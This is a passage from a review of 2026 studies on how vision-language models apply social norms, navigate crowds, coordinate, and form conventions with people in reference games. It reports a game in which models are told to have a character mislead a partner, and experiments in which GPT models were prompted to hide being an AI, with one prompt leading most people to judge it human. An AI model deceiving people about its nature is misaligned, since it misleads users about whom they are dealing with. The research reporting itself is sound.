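If models see the scene but apply the wrong norm, examples of the right norm might help. Rezaei and colleagues tested this with a method called NormThinker. They stored half of the questions in a database, each with a written description of its scene. For a new clip, the system writes a description, finds the five stored scenes with the most similar descriptions, and adds their correct actions to the prompt. For instance, when a person hands a plate to a robot, the system might retrieve a scene of a cashier taking money from a customer's hand.

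The researchers tested GPT-4o on the other half of the questions, and also gave it five randomly chosen cases for comparison:

| Added to GPT-4o's prompt | Right action | Right action and justification |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.9% | 39.8% |
| Five random cases | 51.0% | 41.3% |
| Five similar cases | 54.5% | 49.2% |

Nearly all of the improvement on the main score came from the similarity of the cases. On the action score, however, random cases already produced about six of the ten points gained. Seeing any correct answers may have taught GPT-4o what right answers tend to look like in this test. As far as the published procedure shows, stored and new questions were not separated by video, so some of the "similar" cases may have come from the same recording as the question.

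Rezaei and colleagues also tried the method on 11 questions about footage from a robot's viewpoint. GPT-4o got one fully right without retrieval and five with it, while people got eight. The score of one without retrieval comes from the paper's results table, but the text gives it as 18.2%, or two out of 11. With so few clips, the result only justifies running a larger test.

Retrieving similar cases raised GPT-4o's score close to those of newer models, but it was still more than 40 points below people's. The researchers suspect that training data contain few examples of physical norms. The improvement from retrieval is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

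### Whose norms, and whose options

The 90 annotators all lived in the United States, while the test covers activities from various cultures. The "right" answer is therefore what they considered most appropriate, even in scenes where local people might expect something else. This matters most for categories like proxemics and politeness. Rezaei and colleagues present the test as a description of norms, not a guide to how people should behave.

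GPT-4o probably gained little advantage from having written the options, since several other models outscored it. A more serious problem is that most of the options are actions that a model generated. Someone who saw a hiking partner stuck in the mud might first ask what kind of help the partner wanted, to establish common ground, but the options don't include this. Multiple choice can also make a model look better than it is, by offering an action the model would never have proposed.

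### Robots in crowds

*SocialNav-SUB* (Munje, Tang and colleagues, 2025) puts more weight on perception. It has 4,968 questions about 60 scenes in which a remote-controlled robot moved through crowds on a university campus. The questions fall into three groups: where people are, how they move over time, and whether and how they and the robot affect each other. Each scene lasts 2.5 seconds and contains 6.65 people on average. Numbered circles mark the people in the camera image and on an overhead map of the scene.

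Even people often disagreed about these scenes, so Munje and colleagues did not fix a single right answer. At least five people answered the questions about each scene, and a model's score is its average agreement with them:

agreement = average over all questions of (people who gave the model's answer ÷ people who answered)

If three out of five people say that a pedestrian is avoiding the robot, a model that gives the same answer scores 0.6 on that question. A model that always gave the most popular answer would get the highest possible overall score, 0.74.

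| | All questions | Where people are | How they move | How they interact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular human answer | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Hand-written rules | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| o4-mini | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Average person | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.47 |

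The best model, o4-mini, agreed with people slightly more often than the average person did, but less often than the most popular answer did. Whether it reached human level depends on which of the two it is compared with. The average includes careless answers from online participants, while the most popular answer pools several people's judgement, an advantage no individual has.

The hand-written rules used only the pedestrians' tracked positions, yet they beat every model, even on questions about interaction. Many of these questions evidently depend more on geometry than on knowledge of social norms. For example, whether someone is blocking the robot's path depends largely on where they are and where the robot is going.

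Munje and colleagues also found that better spatial information improved the models' answers about interaction. This is in tension with EgoNormia's finding that perception causes few errors, but the two tests require different information. A model can choose how to help a stuck hiker without knowing exactly how far away he is, whereas a robot crossing a crowd needs to know where everyone is heading. When the models received extra information about the scene, their choices of the robot's next position were also closer to its human operator's, so understanding the scene seems to matter for action as well.

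### Familiar norms in stories and comics

Models do much better when the norm is well known and the story shows plainly whether someone follows it. In *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu (2026) used five such norms: knocking before entering a room, not littering, keeping one's place in a queue, being punctual and offering a seat to an elderly person. GPT-4o wrote six short stories about each norm and turned each into a four-panel comic strip. Five VLMs then answered eight questions about each story and comic, such as what the norm was and whether anyone had broken it.

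On average, the models answered 95.33% of questions correctly for the written stories and 83.58% for the comics. GPT-4o scored highest, at 98.75% on the stories and 92.5% on the comics, and Llama 4 Maverick scored lowest, at 92% and 76.66%. Since the comics told the same stories, the average drop of about 12 points must come from reading the pictures or from flaws in the drawings. The researchers suspect, for example, that praise was hard to recognise in a comic.

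The models had the most trouble with metanorms, which are norms about enforcing other norms. In these stories, someone scolds a person for breaking a norm and then scolds the bystanders who said nothing. The median score on metanorms was 75%, even though most of the questions had yes-or-no answers.

GPT-4o scored 92.5% on the comics and 39.8% on EgoNormia, but the tasks are very different. Six of the eight questions in the comic test offer only two answers, and each story centres on one familiar norm. The question about the hiker requires weighing safety against helpfulness, which isn't necessary for recognising that someone has littered. The high scores on the comics make it unlikely that the models simply lack knowledge of common norms.

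### When a norm decides what "the mug" means

Norms can also determine which object a phrase refers to. In a shared kitchen with one clean mug and two containing old coffee, someone who asks for a mug probably wants the clean one. If they are washing up, they probably want a dirty one. *Where Norms and References Collide* (Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues, 2026) introduces SNIC, a test built around requests like these. It gives language models written scenes, so poor vision can't explain their mistakes.

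The scenes cover seven norms, such as serving with clean items and not cleaning something that a person is using. They also cover two conflicts between norms. In one, a robot that is tidying up has to deal with a hazard before dealing with dirty items. The researchers wrote 120 scenes, tested them on 210 people and kept the 51 scenes in which the expected object received the most votes or tied for the most. They then generated 9,000 variations by changing details such as the type of object.

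Even the strongest models Abrams and colleagues tested had trouble applying norms consistently, especially when a norm was implicit or conflicted with another. They sometimes gave inconsistent answers to nearly identical scenes. This is the clearest sign of a weakness because it doesn't depend on which answer counts as correct.

The answers are less certain. Participants could select several objects, and depending on the norm, only 31% to 65% of responses named the expected object alone. Agreement between participants was also low, at most 0.215 for any norm on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. It was lowest for norms that were the least familiar or had only a few scenes. In a real kitchen, a person who was unsure which mug the speaker meant could ask.

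## Tests in which the model must propose or carry out the action

Tests published in 2026 remove some or all of the help a model gets from a list of options. Models propose actions in their own words, or control characters in simulated rooms and streets. Larger models usually find something sensible to do, but they often ignore norms that affect other people until someone reminds them.

### Proposing actions without a menu

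In *NORA*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) object to EgoNormia's multiple-choice format because real situations don't come with a list of options and often allow several reasonable actions. People who reviewed EgoNormia's official answers often disagreed with them, mainly because the answers gave too little weight to safety and coordination. In a clip of someone mowing a lawn, for example, the official answer was about cleaning up later and overlooked the dangers of mowing.

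Their own test has 1,420 first-person clips. For 190 of them, human annotators listed the visible facts, the reasons to act based on those facts, and the actions those reasons supported. Each clip took 30 to 45 minutes and yielded about three reasonable actions on average. GPT-5.4 annotated the other 1,230 clips. When two people annotated the same 20 clips, their agreement was 0.81 on the set of reasonable actions but only 0.61 on the best one, so a test with a single right answer would penalise some sensible choices.

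The models have to produce facts, reasons and actions too, and the main score combines three parts:

R = (Q_A × Q_F × Q_S)^(1/3)

Q_A measures how well the model's actions match the annotators', Q_F measures how well its facts match theirs, and Q_S measures whether the model connects each action to the right facts and reasons. A model that scores 0.8 on actions, 0.8 on facts and 0.2 on connections gets an overall score of 0.50, although the ordinary average would be 0.60.

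The 12 VLMs often proposed plausible actions and picked out relevant facts. They had more trouble finding the full range of reasonable actions and connecting each one to the right reasons. When asked explicitly for facts, reasons and actions, they supported their chosen action better. Even so, GPT-5.4 scored 0.55 against the human annotations, and GPT-5.2 reached only about 70% of that score.

A bad reason does no harm if the action is right, but it can lead to a bad action when the scene changes. A robot that keeps away from a mower because of the noise might come too close to a quiet one. However, the test scores what models write, so it can't show whether they would carry out their proposals.

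### Copying someone else's action

An action can suit the scene but be wrong for the person choosing it. If two people are moving a sofa and one has lifted the left end, the other should lift the right end instead of copying her. *EgoGapBench* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests whether VLMs can make this distinction. It still uses multiple choice, but the wrong options include what other people in the picture are already doing.

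One photo shows a baseball game from behind home plate. The model must imagine being there and choose something it could do without changing position. The options are to bat, catch the ball, watch from the outfield or judge the pitch as the umpire. Qwen3.5 chose to bat, but the game already has a batter and a catcher, and nobody behind home plate can watch from the outfield, so the correct answer is to judge the pitch.

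All 1,000 questions, based on 440 photos, involve roles that only one person can fill, so copying is always a mistake. The photos don't show the camera holder's hands or feet, which might give away the answer. Some correct answers are active, like judging the pitch, while others are passive, like watching or waiting. These are some of the results, in percent:

| | All questions | Active answer correct | Passive answer correct | Copied someone in the photo* |
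|---|---|---|---|---|
| One human annotator | 94.5 | 93.2 | 97.1 | 3.9 |
| GPT-5.4 (medium reasoning) | 66.1 | 50.9 | 94.3 | 21.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 39.2 | 27.8 | 60.3 | 58.9 |
| Random choice | 30.2 | 30.1 | 30.2 | 50.0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 29.0 | 20.0 | 45.7 | 69.4 |
| GPT-4o | 26.7 | 12.9 | 52.3 | 73.0 |
| InternVL2.5 8B | 16.1 | 17.2 | 14.0 | 77.8 |

*Four-option questions only.

Several models did worse than chance because they tended to choose the visible person's action. GPT-5.4 nearly matched the annotator when the right answer was passive, perhaps partly because watching stands out among options that describe what the players are doing. The human score is only a rough benchmark because it comes from one person who answered 200 questions.

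The same weakness affects EgoNormia. Jung and colleagues took 543 of its questions and replaced the "none" option with an action that someone else in the clip was performing. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell from 66.9% to 32.4%, and the model picked the new option more than half the time. Adding an action from an unrelated clip instead lowered its accuracy only to 62.6%.

Jung and colleagues further trained five open models on an existing collection of first-person examples, and the models' average accuracy fell from 29.9% to 18.2%. Their scores on a separate test of understanding first-person scenes hardly changed. The researchers suspect that models learn to rely on the hands and feet visible in such data instead of working out what someone in the camera's position could do.

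Training on questions from EgoGapBench itself worked better. Qwen3.5's score rose from 29.0% to 75.2%, and from 17.8% to 65.4% on a small set of photos from another source. It copied other people much less, but more often chose actions that were impossible from its position (23.0% of four-option questions, up from 6.3%). It had evidently learned to avoid other people's actions but had not fully learned to work out its own.

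### Sending and reading signals

*Belief Without Behavior* (Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf, 2026) uses a game called MOSAIC to test whether VLMs can make their own intentions clear to a partner and read the partner's. Two simulated characters are in a room with a light-brown box and a dark-brown box, one of which contains a reward. One character, Marie, knows which box has the reward. The other, the participant, has to find out from what she does and says. A VLM controls both characters.

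Each trial has ten rounds. In each round, Marie acts first, then the participant. They can take a step, turn or stay still, and also choose a facial expression. In rounds 3, 6 and 9, the participant asks Marie a question and she answers. After the last round, the box closer to the participant opens. If both are equally close, neither opens.

Before each action, the model receives an image from its character's viewpoint. It also receives a text listing where everyone and everything is, which way the characters are facing, and how they feel about each other and the boxes. Marie prefers the box with the reward.

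Marie is meant to help the participant in half the trials and keep the reward from them in the other half. The researchers also vary whether she should consider what the participant will believe. A helpful Marie should guide the participant to the reward in either case. A competitive Marie should give the reward away by walking towards it if she ignores the participant's beliefs, and mislead the participant if she considers them. Each model plays 50 trials in each of the four conditions and scores a point when a trial ends as expected.

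Yan and colleagues tested 11 VLMs and a text-only language model. (The paper gives the total number of models as 13 in one place and 16 in another, including a reference system.) None of the VLMs did significantly better than 50% in any condition. With 50 trials, a model needed at least 33 expected outcomes to reach significance, so the test could have missed a modest ability. Some models barely moved, and with LLaVA 7B no trial ended as expected because the participant did not reach either box.

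Prompting Marie to consider the participant's beliefs made no reliable difference to the outcomes. But the prompt's wording was to match her strategy to her "theory of mind order", which a small model might not be able to interpret. A plainer instruction might have had more effect.

In one cooperative trial, MiniCPM-V 4.5 had to guide the participant to the dark box. Marie turned to face it with a slightly positive expression, but never stepped towards it. Her gaze and expression apparently had no effect, as the participant still had almost no preference between the boxes after six rounds. Marie also said that the dark box probably held the treasure and helped the participant rule out the light one. This raised the participant's preference for the dark box to about 0.9, and it chose correctly.

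In one trial, even a correct verbal cue failed to guide Qwen3-VL 8B. Marie said that the treasure was in the light box, and the model acknowledged this but then took its only step towards the dark box, as it tended to do regardless of where the reward was.

### Why the signals fail

Yan and colleagues measured separately whether Marie sent clear signals and whether the participant followed them. A trial scores +1 for movement if Marie was mostly closer to the reward box and −1 if she was mostly closer to the other box. Gaze is scored similarly, except that a negative expression reverses its meaning, since someone who frowns at a box seems to dislike it. Most VLMs did not produce consistent signals in both movement and gaze.

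InternVL3.5 14B was the clearest exception. When Marie was cooperating, it consistently made her move and look towards the reward, although her face stayed almost blank. Qwen3-VL 4B also made her move clearly towards the reward, but it did so when she was competing, including in trials where she should have been misleading the participant. In one such trial, she told the participant three times where the treasure was.

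The participants did not use clear signals when they got them. A participant whose choices agree with Marie's signals in 25 trials and go against them in another 25 gets a sensitivity score of 0, and InternVL3.5 14B scored close to 0 in every condition. A VLM's movements can therefore be legible by the researchers' measure even though another copy of the same model fails to read them.

Some of these failures have little to do with understanding other people. In one trial, Marie decided to hint at the light box by moving towards it. The box was on her left, but she chose to move "right forward", towards the dark box. Participants made the same kind of mistake. The scores don't show whether a model planned the right signal but confused left and right, or never planned a signal at all.

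Yan and colleagues tested whether two 8B models used the images by replacing them with blank ones. MiniCPM-V 4.5's behaviour hardly changed, but InternVL3.5's signals became clearer. In cooperative trials where Marie did not have to consider the participant's beliefs, InternVL3.5's movement score rose from 0.04 to 0.56 and its gaze score from 0.12 to 0.54. The share of expected outcomes rose only from 49% to 54% because the participant still didn't follow the signals.

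The researchers suggest that the images distracted InternVL3.5. But the text already gave everyone's position, so the model could play without the images, and the result doesn't show how well it would do if it had to rely on vision. Images may also have mattered more than the researchers conclude, since expected outcomes in the deceptive condition rose from 40% to 69% when the model received a picture that included the other character's face.

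### A reference system that can play the game

The same team's system, PCM-LLM, both sent clear signals and responded to them. A language model handles the conversation, while a separate module tracks what the characters believe and feel and chooses actions by looking ahead. Trials ended as expected 90% and 84% of the time in the two cooperative conditions, 92% when Marie competed without considering beliefs, and 70% when she was meant to deceive.

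In one deceptive trial, the treasure was in the light box. Marie approached it with a look of dislike and said she preferred the dark one. The participant believed her and chose the dark box.

PCM-LLM's results show that the game is playable with the available signals, but they are weaker evidence that VLMs need a similar module. The researchers specified the system's reasoning about other minds by hand. Its two characters also have the advantage of reasoning alike, as did the simulated teams in Faria and colleagues' study.

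Yan and colleagues also trained two InternVL3.5 models to imitate PCM-LLM's individual actions. Both did worse in the cooperative conditions, and neither learned to follow Marie's signals. The researchers suggest rewarding models for the outcome of a whole trial, because a signal may make sense only as part of a longer sequence.

All 11 VLMs are open models with no more than 14 billion parameters. Larger models might confuse left and right less often and follow the instructions better, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest assistants. No people played the game, so it is unclear how well a person would read such limited movements and expressions.

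### Reaching for the same object

Larger models also get in each other's way. *MECoBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had teams of VLMs do household tasks, such as setting a dinner table, in a simulator. The agents could message each other before all acting at the same time. If two agents tried to grab or open the same object, the simulator randomly let one succeed, and the other lost its turn.

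Among teams of two, InternVL3.5 241B had the highest rate of duplicate grabs, at 21.9%, and it did worse in pairs than alone. Qwen3-VL 32B's duplicate-grab rate reached 57.4% in teams of five. Going from one agent to two still raised its success rate from 58% to 75%, with no more steps in total.

Announcing one's plan is a simple way to be legible, and teams did better on tasks where agents announced theirs. Their success rate was 4.6 percentage points higher when the agents could go anywhere and 16.9 points higher when they had to pass objects between rooms. These are correlations, but success also fell when Liu and colleagues turned off all messages, especially in the object-passing tasks.

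These teams contained no people, and agents that act simultaneously can't see another agent reaching and pull back. The duplicate grabs therefore show poor planning more than a failure to give way.

### Following a norm that nobody mentions

*NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro would follow social norms while running ordinary errands in a simulator. For example, the model might have to go to a trash bin across the road, where a crosswalk is visible but the instructions don't mention it. In each of the 550 scenes, which cover 11 types of errand, the model can reach its goal with or without breaking a norm.

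The models see a first-person image of the scene and a copy with the objects numbered. They write a plan using a fixed list of actions, such as taking an object or speaking to someone, and the simulator carries it out. The scores depend on what the models do, so they get no credit for describing a norm and then breaking it.

The models reached the goal in 67.4% of trials but followed the norm in only 24.7%. In nearly half of all trials (779 out of 1,650), they reached the goal but broke the norm.

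To find out whether the models knew the norms, Zhao and colleagues repeated the trials with a general reminder, such as "Please follow traffic rules", and then with the specific rule, such as using the crosswalk. This is how often the models followed the norm, in percent:

| | No reminder | General reminder | Specific rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| All errands | 24.7 | 43.9 | 63.8 |
| Speaking to someone who is in the way | 38.0 | 90.0 | 97.0 |
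| Approaching someone before talking | 33.3 | 31.3 | 74.7 |
| Staying out of a private room | 0.7 | 16.7 | 71.3 |
| Returning a shared object | 0.0 | 10.7 | 50.0 |
| Washing used dishes | 0.0 | 0.0 | 42.7 |
| Using the crosswalk | 37.3 | 42.7 | 38.7 |
| Waiting in a queue | 9.3 | 35.3 | 32.0 |

The scores of zero for returning objects and washing dishes may exaggerate the problem. Both norms require an action after the model has reached its goal, and the trial ends when the model decides it has finished. A model that eats the bread and stops may be taking the instruction too literally, but a person might also leave the plate to wash later.

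Models also sometimes followed a norm without completing the errand. When told not to interrupt conversations, they complied 92.7% of the time, but they asked for directions without interrupting anyone in only 42.7% of trials. Across all errands, they achieved the goal and followed the norm 50.6% of the time when given the specific rule, up from 20.3% without a reminder.

Further tests with Gemini 3 Pro suggest that it has trouble noticing when a norm applies. It followed the norm in 21.6% of trials without help and in 24.5% when it was given five general norms retrieved from a large database. A written description of the relevant parts of the scene raised the rate to 67.1%. Retrieval helped GPT-4o more in EgoNormia, but there the system retrieved correct actions from similar scenes.

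However, the descriptions included hints beyond what was visible. The one for the private room included an instruction to consider whether to enter, and the one for the dishes included the facts that the food would make the plate dirty and that a sink was nearby. A fairer test of perception would leave out such hints. In a more realistic version, a small VLM wrote a reminder based on the image and the goal, and Gemini 3 Pro then followed the norm 50.2% of the time.

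The general reminder increased compliance by 19 percentage points without stating the rule, so the models must have already known many of the norms they had been breaking. This increase is the best estimate of the gap between knowing a norm and acting on it. Stating the specific rule added another 20 points, which may be partly because the models didn't know some norms or didn't connect them with the scene. Even after reading the rule, they broke the norm in 36% of trials. Reading it made almost no difference to whether they used the crosswalk, and the main problem in that errand seems to have been planning a route that followed the rule.

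## Experiments pairing people with models

Simulated partners can't show how people cope with a VLM's way of communicating. In two experiments from 2026, people played reference games online with a model, and these mixed pairs did much worse than pairs of people. In one of the experiments, pairs of models ended up more accurate than pairs of people, so a model that works well with a copy of itself can still be a poor partner for a person.

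### The basket game with a model in either role

Zeng and colleagues tested 89 pairs in the basket game. Besides the 32 human pairs, there were 18 pairs of models, 22 pairs in which a person directed and a model matched, and 17 in which a model directed and a person matched. Partners saw their score after each of the four rounds. The matcher had to find the 12 target baskets in a set of 18. (The paper's text says 16, but its picture of the full set shows 18.)

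The participants were fluent English speakers in the United States. They knew their partner would be a person or an AI, but not which. After the researchers excluded sessions in which people cheated or ignored the instructions, about 60% of the human pairs remained, so the human scores come from fairly careful players.

The model was GPT-5.2, with reasoning set to "none" to avoid long pauses in the chat. Before each message, it still had to note what made the basket distinctive and which other baskets its partner might confuse with it. It also received all the earlier messages, so it could have reused any name that had worked.

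The table shows the average change from one round to the next, with an asterisk where the change is statistically significant:

| | Two people | Two models | Model directs, person matches | Person directs, model matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in round 1 | 80% | 92% | 85% | Lowest of the four |
| Change in accuracy (points) | +4.0* | −5.3* | −15.3* | −1.1 |
| Change in total words | −74.9* | +10.6 | −24.7 | −129.1 |
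| Change in turns | −4.1* | −0.3 | +0.2 | −5.7* |
| Change in content words used to describe baskets | −36.6* | −1.8 | −37.3* | −32.0* |
| Change in overlap with the previous round | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.1* | 0.0 |

Pairs of people became more accurate with less effort. They used roughly 450 words in the first round and about 75 fewer in each round after that. More than half of the words in their descriptions came from the round before.

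Pairs of models started out more accurate than people, but their accuracy fell from 92.2% to 90.1%, 84.4% and finally 76.6%. They used 1,355 words in the first round and 1,384 in the last, with about 30 turns in each. Their descriptions stayed at about 37 content words per basket. About 60% of the words in these descriptions came from the round before, but this reuse doesn't look like entrainment because the descriptions didn't get shorter. Model matchers tended to confirm a placement by repeating the whole description, while people just typed "done" or "got it".

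Accuracy fell fastest when a model directed a person. Starting at 85% and dropping 15.3 points per round, accuracy would be about 40% in round 4. The model's descriptions became shorter after the first round, but they also shared fewer and fewer words with earlier ones, so the matcher had to keep interpreting new wording for familiar baskets.

When a person directed a model, accuracy was low from the start and did not improve. These pairs also needed the most words and turns. The human directors used only about 100 more content words per round to describe the baskets than with human matchers, so much of the extra effort probably went into questions and confirmations. The dialogue about the rabbit-shaped basket, in which the model kept asking for confirmation, comes from one of these games.

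### A repair that did not last

In one game with a model as director, a misunderstanding returned after the partners had cleared it up. The target was a rounded basket with an almost black handle, and another basket looked very similar. In round 1, the human matcher pointed out that two baskets fitted the description. The model then described the target as darker, with a narrower band below the rim, and the matcher placed it correctly.

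The pair now had a way to tell the two baskets apart, but in round 2 the model gave another full description and left out the comparison that had solved the problem. The matcher had to ask four questions, including whether the band had a zigzag pattern, to find the basket again. A human pair with the same problem later referred to the basket as "the one we worked hard on last time".

In round 3, the model described a basket shaped like a cat's head instead of the target. The matcher couldn't have known this was a mistake, because the set contained such a basket. In round 4, the model described another wrong basket, and the matcher objected that it was already in place. The model replied "Got it" and said the basket was correct for the current position, which led the matcher into another error.

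The model could answer questions about a basket's details, but it did not carry the answers over to the next round. It also did not respond to the objection by checking which basket it was supposed to describe. Zeng and colleagues observed that some human matchers asked questions at first and then gave up, apparently because they realised their partner couldn't communicate well.

The transcript also shows that accuracy fell not only because of poor grounding but because model directors sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order after the first round. One such mistake can cause two wrong placements, because the matcher puts a basket in the wrong position and then can't use it in the right one. A director that lost track of the pictures would make these mistakes even if its descriptions were short and clear.

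### How people rated their partners

After the game, participants answered five questions about their partner, such as how capable and adaptable the partner was. Average ratings ranged from 4.25 to 4.88 out of 5 for human partners and from 2.12 to 3.18 for GPT-5.2. Participants whose director was the model gave the lowest average rating when asked whether the collaboration had improved.

Most people also recognised that the model was an AI. On a scale from 0 (definitely AI) to 100 (definitely human), they gave human partners an average of 77 and GPT-5.2 an average of 13, although the model was prompted not to reveal that it was an AI. The ratings may therefore partly reflect people's attitudes to AI. They may also partly reflect disappointment with a low score. Familiarity with AI doesn't explain the difference, since people in the human and mixed pairs had similar experience with it.

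### Tangrams with alternating roles

In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones and colleagues used GPT-5 and ten tangrams. Each pair went through the tangrams five times, for a total of 50 turns. Partners swapped roles every turn and could not ask questions.

The model received the same instructions as people, plus some about formatting, and its reasoning setting was "low". The researchers analysed data from 109 students, who did not know whether their partner was a person or an AI.

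| | Two people | Two models | Person and model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the first block of ten turns | 81% | 56% | 54% |
| Accuracy in the last block | 93% | 99% | About 70% |
| Words per description in the first block | 20 | 58 | In between |
| Words per description in the last block | 6 | 56 | About 30 |
| Word overlap in the last block | 0.43 | About twice that of people | 0.30 |

Pairs of models learned quickly, reaching 86% accuracy by the second block and 99% by the fourth, but they kept using long descriptions. Mixed pairs also improved, but by the end they were still less accurate than human pairs had been at the start.

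The overlap scores are not comparable with those from the basket game, because Jones and colleagues used a different formula:

overlap = (distinct words that occur in both descriptions) ÷ (distinct words that occur in either)

If a description of ten different words shrinks to two of them, this formula gives 2 ÷ 10, or 0.2, while the basket formula would give 1. The tangram measure therefore gives pairs a lower score for shortening their descriptions, and the models scored higher than people partly because the models didn't shorten theirs.

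People mostly described the figures with analogies, such as "the ice skater", whereas GPT-5 tended to list the shapes and their positions. GPT-5-mini sorted the descriptions and classed 68% of those in human pairs as analogical and 12% as geometric. In pairs of models, 5% were analogical, 38% were geometric and 57% combined the two. In pairs of one person and one model, 24% were analogical, 23% were geometric and 52% combined the two.

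This difference may help explain why the models' descriptions stayed long. A partner who has understood the ice skater analogy needs to hear only "ice skater" next time, but a list of triangles loses information whenever the director drops one. However, analogies work only if the partner can see the same likeness.

When people were paired with a model, they often proposed short names that the model did not adopt. They also wrote longer messages to the model than people wrote to each other, which made it harder for the pair to develop a short convention.

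Jones and colleagues also checked whether directors stayed closer to their previous description if it had worked. Directors did so in every combination of partners except when GPT-5 directed a person. A director that changes a successful description loses the benefit of what its partner has just learned. But this analysis was exploratory, and the lack of a significant effect in one combination doesn't prove that the model behaved differently there.

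### A prompt for humanlike brevity

Mixed pairs might have failed only because people found the model's long, geometric descriptions hard to use. In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues prompted GPT-5 to use analogies, keep its descriptions very short and shorten them further over the game. They adjusted the prompt until games between two copies of the model resembled human games. A figure might first be described as a leaping dancer with a diamond head and a long right arm, and later only as "leaping dancer".

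The experiment had 142 participants: 32 human pairs, 39 people who played with GPT-5 under the original prompt, and 39 who played with it under the new one. With the new prompt, descriptions in mixed pairs were no longer than those in human pairs. Accuracy also improved over the original prompt, though the difference was barely significant (p = 0.04). Both accuracy and word overlap remained well below the levels of human pairs.

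The result shows that the model saying too much is not the only reason mixed pairs fail. A lack of analogies can't fully explain the failures either, since 53% of the descriptions in mixed pairs were analogical under the new prompt. With this prompt, GPT-5 also stayed closer to descriptions that had worked before.

Jones and colleagues conclude that partners need to interpret the figures in similar ways before they can form conventions. Two copies of GPT-5 have the same training, so they are likely to see the same dancer in a figure, but a person might see something else. Pairs of models given the new prompt were both brief and accurate, which fits this explanation. However, the researchers had tuned the prompt on games between models, so this result isn't an independent test of the explanation.

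The model was prompted to use fewer words as the game went on, so it may have shortened some descriptions before its partner understood them, which could also explain the remaining gap. The model was also the matcher in half of the turns, so some errors may have come from its difficulty understanding people's descriptions.

The gap may not be permanent. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* reports that human listeners formed conventions with a model trained to communicate successfully and briefly.

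The new prompt also made the model harder to recognise as AI. In the second experiment, 59% of people who played with this version thought it was human, compared with 12% for the original prompt and 84% for human partners. Suspicion of AI is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the mixed pairs' errors. But people may expect a partner that writes like a person to have understood things that it hasn't.

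### Why pairs of models declined in one game and not the other

Pairs of models lost accuracy with baskets but reached 99% with tangrams. Part of this difference is due to their starting accuracy. GPT-5 scored 56% in the first block, which left it far more room to improve than GPT-5.2, which started at 92%.

The tangram game also made learning easier. Its players saw the right answer after every choice, while basket players saw their results only at the end of a round. Alternating roles gave each model practice in both describing and choosing. The tangram game also highlighted the figure that the director had to describe, so there was no sequence to lose track of. Finally, analogies work better for tangrams than for a set of mostly similar baskets.

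Zeng and colleagues tested two other possible causes, the prompt and the reasoning setting, in additional games between copies of GPT-5.2. This is the accuracy in each round, in percent:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment (no reasoning) | 92.2 | 90.1 | 84.4 | 76.6 |
| Simpler prompt | 100.0 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 75.0 |
| Low reasoning | 100.0 | 91.7 | 100.0 | 91.7 |
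| Medium reasoning | 91.7 | 91.7 | 100.0 | 91.7 |
| High reasoning | 91.7 | 91.7 | 83.3 | 100.0 |

The simpler prompt left out the communication norms and the notes before each message, but accuracy still fell. With reasoning, accuracy ended at 91.7% or higher. The researchers saw no evidence of growing common ground in these games because accuracy did not rise steadily, but a pair that starts with 11 or 12 of 12 baskets right has little room to improve. A comparison with the main experiment is more useful and suggests that reasoning prevented much of the decline. Conversations with reasoning were still long, with even the low-reasoning pair using 1,134 words in the last round. However, the researchers ran each variation only once or twice, so a single misplaced basket could noticeably change the result.

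They also paired GPT-5.2 with other models. Games with Gemini 3 Pro ended at 50% accuracy, whichever model directed, and games with Claude Opus 4.5 did not exceed 62.5% in any round. Two capable models can evidently be poor partners for each other, which fits the view that copies of one model benefit from interpreting pictures in the same way.

Researchers from both teams then worked together to resolve the disagreement. For *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Paige and colleagues (2026) ran 40 basket games between copies of GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.5. In half of the conditions, they used an "implicit" prompt, asking the models to be concise but informative, as in the original basket study. In the others, they used an "explicit" prompt, telling the director to use only one or two words in later rounds.

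With the implicit prompt, GPT-5.2 used an average of 1,251 words per round and GPT-5.5 used 710. The explicit prompt reduced these averages by 63% and 76%, respectively. With that prompt, GPT-5.5's descriptions shortened from about five words per basket in round 1 to fewer than three in round 5, with an overlap of 1.00 and an accuracy of 97.5%. GPT-5.2's descriptions also became brief, but its accuracy dropped to 92.5% in the last round.

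The two original studies are consistent on the length of descriptions. In the first tangram experiment, too, models given the same instructions as people didn't shorten their descriptions much. They did so only when a prompt told them to. Other tangram games had similar results. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) reports little shortening between copies of GPT-5, and *TRACE* (2026) cites a study by Zhao and Conwell (2025) in which none of five VLMs formed conventions with other models as people do.

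Zeng, Paige and colleagues attribute the conflicting results to the style of the prompt rather than to other differences between the tasks. But prompt style can't explain the conflict over accuracy, because accuracy was high in the new basket games even with the implicit prompt. Something else must have caused the earlier decline.

The most likely cause is how the original study presented the pictures. It put the picture of the current round's baskets at the start of the model's input, before everything from earlier rounds. The follow-up put the newest picture last and kept each earlier picture next to the conversation it belonged to. It also gave the matcher clearer information about which positions were still empty and which baskets it had already chosen.

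The original prompts also included the misleading statement that feedback from previous rounds showed "DIFFERENT baskets", although the 12 targets were the same in every round and only their order changed. The instructions for people did not include this statement. The follow-up prompts explained that the same baskets would return and instructed the models to reuse useful names. The researchers made all these changes together, so it isn't clear which mattered most.

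The games between people and GPT-5.2 used the original setup, so the same problem probably caused part of the 15-point drop per round with a model director. The follow-up had no human participants, so it can't show how much. But mixed pairs also did poorly in the tangram game, which had no sequence to follow and no misleading prompt. The evidence that people and models work badly together is therefore stronger than the evidence that their accuracy gets worse over time.

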